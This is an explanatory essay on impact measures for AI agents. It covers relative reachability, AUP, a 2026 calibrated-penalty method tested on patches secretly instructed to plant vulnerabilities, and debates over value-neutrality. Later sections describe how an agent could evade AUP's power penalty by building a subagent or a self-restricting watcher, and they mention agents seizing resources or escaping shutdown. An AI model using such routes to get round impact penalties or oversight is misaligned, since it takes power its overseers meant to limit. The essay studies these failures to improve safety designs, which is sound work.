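The most surprising result was that five random auxiliary functions were enough. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others. That is plausible, but the result is easier to get on a small board. A random function assigns a value to every layout of the board, so a crate stuck in a corner cuts the agent off from good layouts under almost any function. Random functions may be much less informative in a large world. For harder settings, the researchers suggested using a few goals relevant to the task, such as handling vases or cleaning. Someone would have to choose those goals, which would bring human concerns into the weights.

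Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also worked, without sacrificing task performance, in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells evolve by fixed rules.

### A version for language models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP's penalty to language-model agents. They replaced the Q-values with scores from a panel of overseers, which may be weaker models. An action's penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. They also stopped fixing λ in advance. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates

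λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and η is the step size. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss converges to α or below, even for an adversarial sequence of situations, provided the baseline action is harmless and every other action has a positive penalty.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of carrying a secret instruction to plant a vulnerability. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, used ten calls to score each patch, with access to only four files from the project.

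| Selection rule | Vulnerable patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least thorough patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated penalty, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated penalty, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to the chosen rate, but at α = 0.05 it lost most of the benefit of the better patches. This may be partly because it uses AUP's absolute value, which penalizes a patch the overseers like much better than the baseline as much as one they dislike by the same margin. The method lost less in a text-adventure game with labelled ethical violations, where α = 0.15 cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps and hardly changed the agent's reward. In a second game, α = 0.10 cut them from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

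Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed λ in a gridworld where the risk of harming animals rose and fell with the seasons. Both agents had violation rates of about 23%, but the calibrated agent earned 70 and the one with a fixed λ earned 62.

A planted vulnerability is a side effect in that the repair doesn't need it, but the agent planted it on instruction. The harmful favours in *The Helpful Agent Problem* are closer to the broken vase.

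The calibration also reverses Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of gradually lowering a heavy penalty, since λ can start at zero and rises only after harm. In the software experiment, with η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a harmful patch raised λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowered it by 0.015, so nineteen harmless patches offset one harmful patch. This may be acceptable for bugs that someone can find and fix. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, which require separate monitoring of individual actions.

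### Which design they resemble

The stated aims suggest that relative reachability is a low side effects method and AUP is a low impact method. Krakovna told AXRP that a side effect is an impact unnecessary for the agent's objective, and described the research as "minimalistic value alignment". Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that could still serve the right goal after its designers corrected a mistaken one, and Turner later wrote of building agents with limited impact that do not seek power.

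The formulas are more mixed. Both methods weight changes without regard to human concern, and both take doing nothing as the default, as in Armstrong's low impact AI. But an agent under either penalty may change the world a great deal if the task's reward is high enough, as a low side effects AI may. Neither method needs the special exemption for the omelette that a low impact AI would need. This mix is convenient, but it lacks both the guaranteed limit on total impact that low impact provides and the weights that distinguish serious harms from trivial ones in low side effects. The 2026 version is closer to low side effects, because the overseers' instructions and the definition of loss both express human concerns.

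Much depends on λ, which sets the size of the penalty relative to the reward. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designers' degree of doubt about the reward they have written. Designers with serious doubts would set λ high and get an agent that does very little, much like a low impact AI. If they trusted their reward, they would set λ low, and the agent would avoid only the damage it could avoid without giving up much reward.

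## Two problems for both designs: human values and subagents

An impact measure is value-neutral if it uses no information about what people care about. Relative reachability and AUP are value-neutral in their basic form, and much of their appeal is that designers could use them before anyone had worked out how to teach human values to an AI. By 2019 Armstrong had come to believe that no value-neutral measure could work, and he applied this criticism to his own earlier proposals too.

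### The yellow light

In a March 2019 post, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong imagines a team that announces a low impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three outputs each turn on a colored light (green, red or blue). The team can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Nobody would call the AI low impact if it might start a war.

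But a utility function could award 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during a certain hour, and subtract 10^(10^10) points if one does. By that function, the war is the low impact option and the yellow light is a catastrophe. Armstrong agrees that this utility function is stupid, but it is possible, so an AI that had a low impact by every possible function would have to satisfy it too. To exclude it, designers need a standard for which functions are reasonable, and that standard has to reflect human values. Physics doesn't supply one, because strictly speaking, every action is irreversible. Walking across a room changes its air currents as permanently as breaking a vase changes the vase.

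One commenter compared this to the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no method works well on every conceivable problem. Researchers often get good results anyway, because real problems aren't arbitrary. An AI that had learned sensible concepts might never treat the yellow-light function as a reasonable goal. Armstrong replied that this was his point, since someone has to define "reasonable" at least in part. They disagreed about how hard this would be. Armstrong thought it much harder than the rest of the problem, but his evidence was mainly his own failed attempts.

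### A bucket beside a pool

Armstrong gave a more everyday example in *Reversible changes* (26 August 2019). A robot has to wade through a shallow pool to reach its destination. A bucket in front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people want from the water. If they care only about the quantity, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they care about the salts, restoring the mixture takes a lot of work. If they care about the particular molecules, the robot can't undo the kick. Suppose that refilling the bucket takes 2 steps and restoring the salts takes 200. With γ = 0.99, the same kick lowers the reachability of the original state by about 0.02 if the AI's description of a state records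 only the quantity of water, by 0.87 if it also records the salts, and by 1 if it records every molecule.

Armstrong suggests that the bucket might hold ordinary water, water carefully balanced for an industrial process, or water from the last bath someone's adored husband took before he died.

Armstrong added a note to the post explaining why telling the robot to go round the bucket doesn't solve the problem. The robot can't know that the bucket matters to nobody, so the instruction amounts to avoiding anything that could do large, irreversible harm according to some utility function. Every action does such harm according to some function, so a robot that followed this rule would never act. It has to be able to kick the bucket when the contents don't matter and the kick is worthwhile, and both of those are human judgements.

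This argument works against a strict ban, but not against a penalty that averages over many goals, as AUP's does, because the yellow-light function can count for very little in the average. The result then depends on which goals the designers include and how they weight them, so they may still need to use human preferences to make those choices.

### The replies

Turner objected that Armstrong had misunderstood the aim. He said AUP is meant to keep the agent from taking power away from people, so they can still get it to do what they want. He agreed that it is very hard to infer from observing the world what would affect people least, but said AUP doesn't try to. He expected an AUP agent to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change the agent's ability to pursue most goals, and he saw no real risk in leaving it alone. Armstrong agreed about the bucket, but said that in other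 situations the robot would have to kick something equivalent to get anything done.

Turner's reply sets a lower standard than Armstrong's. The robot could spill the bath water and still meet Turner's standard, because the person who loses the water can still give the robot orders.

He gave a fuller answer five weeks later in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019). He argued that researchers should have asked why people find some events a big deal, instead of how different two states of the world are. On this account, an event has an impact on you if it changes your ability to get what you want. Losing your keys, for example, changes what you can do even though it changes the world very little.

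This definition handles the bucket well, because it counts spilling the bath water as a large impact on the one person who treasures it. But it depends on what that person wants, which AUP's formula leaves out. AUP measures the agent's own abilities and relies on these to indicate whether people have kept theirs. A commenter also pointed out that an AI trying to preserve people's own estimates of what they could attain could succeed by deceiving them. Turner agreed that the definition wasn't yet precise enough to use as an explicit objective.

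Michael Cohen thought AUP might tell the buckets apart without any information about human preferences. For most utility functions, the particular molecules in the bucket don't matter, so an identical mixture restores nearly all the value. If the mixture is useful, losing it costs about as much as replacing it. An expensive industrial solution would then carry a larger penalty than pool water, as people would want. Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this way. Even if it does, the bath water remains a problem because hardly any goals depend on it, so the average penalty for spilling it would be close to zero although it is irreplaceable.

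Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested judging the bucket's importance by its physical consequences instead. If slightly wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, the AI can predict an enormous release of energy and treat the bucket as important for that reason alone. Armstrong answered that physical measures like this don't match people's views of what counts as an acceptable substitute. Someone who needs any liquid at all would accept purple-tinted alcohol, whereas the bereaved owner would accept no substitute. Hobson's test seems useful for spotting disasters, but the AI can't use it to recognize sentimental value.

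Krakovna thought the talk of molecules had distracted everyone from Armstrong's main point, which is that a value-neutral measure gives the same penalty for a treasured bucket as for a worthless one. She proposed two remedies. Designers can lower the weight of the whole penalty for an important task, such as putting out a fire on the far side of the pool. They can also give separate weights to particular states or goals.

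Adjusting β can't replace giving the buckets separate weights. Suppose that kicking either bucket saves time worth 0.1 and that the deviation measure is 0.2 in both cases. With β = 0.4, the penalty is 0.08, and the robot kicks both buckets. With β = 0.6, the penalty is 0.12, and the robot kicks neither. No value of β makes it kick the bucket of pool water but spare the bucket of bath water. That requires separate weights, which someone has to supply. Krakovna suggested that the AI might infer them from the state in which it finds the world. A bucket that someone has labelled, covered and kept for years probably matters to them, although an AI would need to know a fair amount about people to conclude that.

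### Some human values, but not all

Krakovna added that impact measures don't have to be value-neutral, as long as they need less information about human preferences than teaching an AI human values in general. Armstrong replied that in that case they fully agreed. He thinks a low impact AI needs some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. His March post gives the example of advice not to smash vases needlessly or worry about convection currents, which people of almost any moral or political outlook would accept.

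By 2021 Krakovna had taken a firmer position, telling AXRP that a measure probably can't be both value-neutral and useful, a point she credited to the researcher Rohin Shah. She wasn't sure how much she liked the bucket example. She now expected preferences to enter mainly through the AI's description of the world, which should be as coarse as possible while still recording every difference that people care about. It should distinguish green vases from red ones if anyone prefers green, but ignore the positions of molecules. A household robot might learn such a description from ordinary chores.

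She was less certain that all this would be easier than teaching an AI human values directly. One possible advantage is that people could inspect a separate impact penalty more easily than a single reward function that covers everything.

A value-neutral penalty is also worth keeping as a default. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri argue that the world has practically infinitely many possible states and that people can assign reliable values to only a few of them, so some blanket rule has to cover the rest. But they object that relative reachability and AUP don't distinguish good high impact from bad, which would be a serious handicap for an AI that had to protect people from a hostile AI. They ran no experiments, but this objection follows from the formulas, which ignore whether a change is good. Their claim about the number of states is an assumption,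 though a plausible one. Together the two points favour human weights wherever the designers know what matters, and a neutral penalty for everything else.

In 2017, low impact seemed to need far less knowledge of human values than low side effects did, because changes to Venus can reveal a large impact even if nobody cares about Venus. The bucket example makes this gap smaller, since designers of a low impact AI still have to decide whether the salts in a bucket belong on the list of variables. The AI can hardly do anything if they include every such detail, but it may destroy things people treasure if they include none.

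Low impact still requires designers to specify less about human values than low side effects does. Low impact designers only have to decide which changes the AI should notice, and if they forget the bath water, someone loses it. Low side effects designers have to decide how much each change matters compared with a cure for cancer. If they get a weight wrong, the AI may sacrifice something important to get the cure.

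### A second agent

Armstrong warned about manipulation and subagents at the end of his 2017 post. A subagent is a second agent that the first one builds or starts. In February 2020 he described how a subagent could defeat a penalty on power.

His example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) is a gridworld with a very long corridor. The agent earns a reward when a robot stands on a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can jump anywhere from then on, which makes it very powerful in this small world. To prevent this, the designers give the agent one auxiliary goal, to stand on a red button that it can reach only by teleporting. The agent's ability to pursue this goal depends on how far it is from a teleporter. It starts two moves away, and a heavy penalty on any change in that ability makes it zigzag down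 the corridor to stay at that distance.

Now suppose there are spare parts nearby. The agent builds a second robot without changing its own distance from the teleporter, switches the robot on, and does nothing forever. The robot, now a subagent, walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The agent prefers this plan as long as its own walk would have taken at least a few turns longer than building the robot.

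Once the agent does nothing, its action matches AUP's stepwise inaction baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty. In Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), the agent avoids this by programming the subagent to stay still for its first two turns. The agent's quickest way to the auxiliary goal is still to walk there itself, so its measured ability doesn't change.

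The inaction baseline closes part of the loophole, because it compares the present with a world in which the agent never built anything. Under relative reachability, a vase that the subagent breaks then counts as much as one that the agent breaks, provided the description of each state doesn't depend on which robot is which. AUP does less well, because it still measures only what the first agent could attain. The subagent can become very powerful as long as it doesn't change what the first agent could attain. For example, it mustn't press the red button or promise to carry the first agent to it.

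Armstrong argues that a rule against having the power to do something thus becomes a rule against doing it. This weaker rule resembles the twenty billion questions, which penalise changes but not the power to cause them. AUP would therefore lose its main advantage over the Venus alarm, the ability to detect a quiet takeover.

The penalty on lost abilities is harder to evade with a subagent. If the agent has only one pair of legs and gives them to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs a penalty. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the purpose of AUP much more than the purpose of relative reachability, which penalises only losses. AUP's failure is also more worrying, because an AI that gains power can do more damage than one that loses it.

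Designers might try to add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but they would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong imagines that the agent sends a boulder rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn towards the button, and a robot with a rigid program is hardly different. Even without a subagent, the agent could disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past the red button, without ever becoming more able to reach it.

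A commenter suggested dropping the comparison with doing nothing, then realized that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. The formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Any fix that treats them differently needs some information about people, which brings back the problem of the bucket.

Krakovna suspected that the stepwise baseline caused the problem and added subagents to her list of its defects. She expected AUP to avoid the problem if it used the inaction baseline, but Armstrong's analysis suggests that it would only partly do so. Turner called the problem the main open challenge in impact measurement, though he saw it as a flaw in the design, not as evidence that designers must specify human values. He later tried replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal and penalising the agent only for becoming better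 at achieving that goal. Armstrong found that an agent could still build a subagent by programming it to hold the agent back for one turn.

The change also created a gap. A critic imagined an AI whose task is to design viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and start a pandemic, because that doesn't help it design viruses.

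Armstrong worked this out by hand for very simple worlds, and no trained agent had discovered the trick. A penalty with many auxiliary goals would be harder to evade. He replies that if a person can find such loopholes in simple cases, a much more capable AI could probably find them in harder ones. Designers would be unwise to rely on an AI failing to find them.

### The sceptics and Turner's answers

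Some researchers had doubted the whole approach before the subagent argument appeared. In April 2019 Turner asked for their best reasons. He was responding to a comment by Oliver Habryka, who had recommended a grant for Turner's research but predicted that impact measures would contribute little to solving the core problems of AI alignment.

Turner quoted Paul Christiano, who doubted that disaster would come from an AI that had a large impact when it was meant to have a small one. Christiano expected increasingly capable AIs to change the world faster and faster, until people could no longer understand or steer what was happening. He wanted AIs that would help people negotiate, predict and improve their institutions in such a world, and he didn't see why the bad outcomes would involve more impact than the good ones. This is a strong objection to low impact as a general strategy. A low side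 effects AI could at least do the work Christiano had in mind, but only if its weights covered slow political and social harms, which are among the hardest to define.

Abram Demski worried that adding a slightly wrong penalty could make a nearly good goal worse, because an AI that optimises hard against a flawed measure tends to find its flaws. He preferred methods that limit how hard the AI optimises.

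In another exchange, a sceptic said that a penalty works only if the designers specify both the goal and the penalty correctly. Turner asked why getting the penalty right wasn't enough. The sceptic replied that if the goal greatly overvalues some outcome, the AI will knowingly accept a large, accurately measured penalty to get it. A firm ceiling on impact would meet this objection, but a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh doesn't.

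Wei Dai thought that negative side effects in the real world were too complex to capture, and that AUP dealt with this by aiming only to prevent catastrophes. An AI that was safe only in that sense would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better widget, because it might still do a lot of lesser harm. People could justify using it only for work that reduced even greater dangers.

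Daniel Filan's doubts arose from the fact that running a computer gives off heat, which changes the weather and, in turn, when people meet and which children they have. A measure that ignores such effects needs a description of the world close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Filan thought that once designers had that description, they might as well teach the AI human values and drop the penalty. Krakovna shared part of this concern. She expected randomly chosen goals to depend mostly on the positions of air molecules, and noted that an AI whose perception was too coarse to detect molecules might also miss poisonous gas in a room.

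Turner replied that these objections treated impact as a change in the world, whereas he meant a change in what agents can do. He asked Filan to consider an AUP agent with a single auxiliary goal, whose reward is 1 while the agent is active and 0 otherwise. Air molecules and future children hardly affect that goal, but seizing resources or escaping shutdown does. Filan answered that a choice of goals is a way of describing the world, and that a description too different from the human one would either block all useful action or fail to prevent harm.

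Turner's example is probably the best case for a value-neutral measure. The measure needs no information about human values because it is meant to detect only power. For the same reason, it can't protect the vase or the bath water, so it is of little use to a low side effects AI. An agent could also evade it in much the way Armstrong described. Turner later gave the example of an agent that builds a machine to watch it and restrict it whenever it tries to prolong its own survival. The agent's measured power would then stay the same however much real power it gained.

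Armstrong eventually agreed, broadly, with those who doubted that impact measures would be useful in practice. He still defended the research, which he thought had taught him a good deal about why AIs might seek power.
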